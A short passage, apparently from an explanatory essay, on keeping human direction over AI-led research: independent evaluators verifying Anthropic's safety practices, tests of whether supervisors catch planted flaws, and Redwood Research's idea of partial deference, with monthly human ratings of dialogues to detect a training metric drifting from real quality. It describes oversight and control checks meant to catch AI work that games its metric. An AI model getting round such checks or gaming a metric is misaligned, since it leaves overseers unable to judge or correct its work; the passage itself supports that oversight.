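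Human direction is more likely to last where people can still judge the result and where competitors follow the same rules. If every leading company had to show that people had independent grounds for important decisions, none would fall behind by taking the time. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators verify its safety practices. They could also test whether supervisors catch planted flaws, which would be a better measure of human control than the share of work that Claude leads. Without binding rules, a company could stop such tests when they became inconvenient. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, it is far from certain that the industry will face anything beyond self-regulation.

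Partial deference is another option, and Redwood Research expects it to matter well before anyone defers fully. In the deception project, the researcher could let agents choose the training method but still have people rate a fresh sample of dialogues every month. If those ratings stopped matching the metric, she would know to take the work back.
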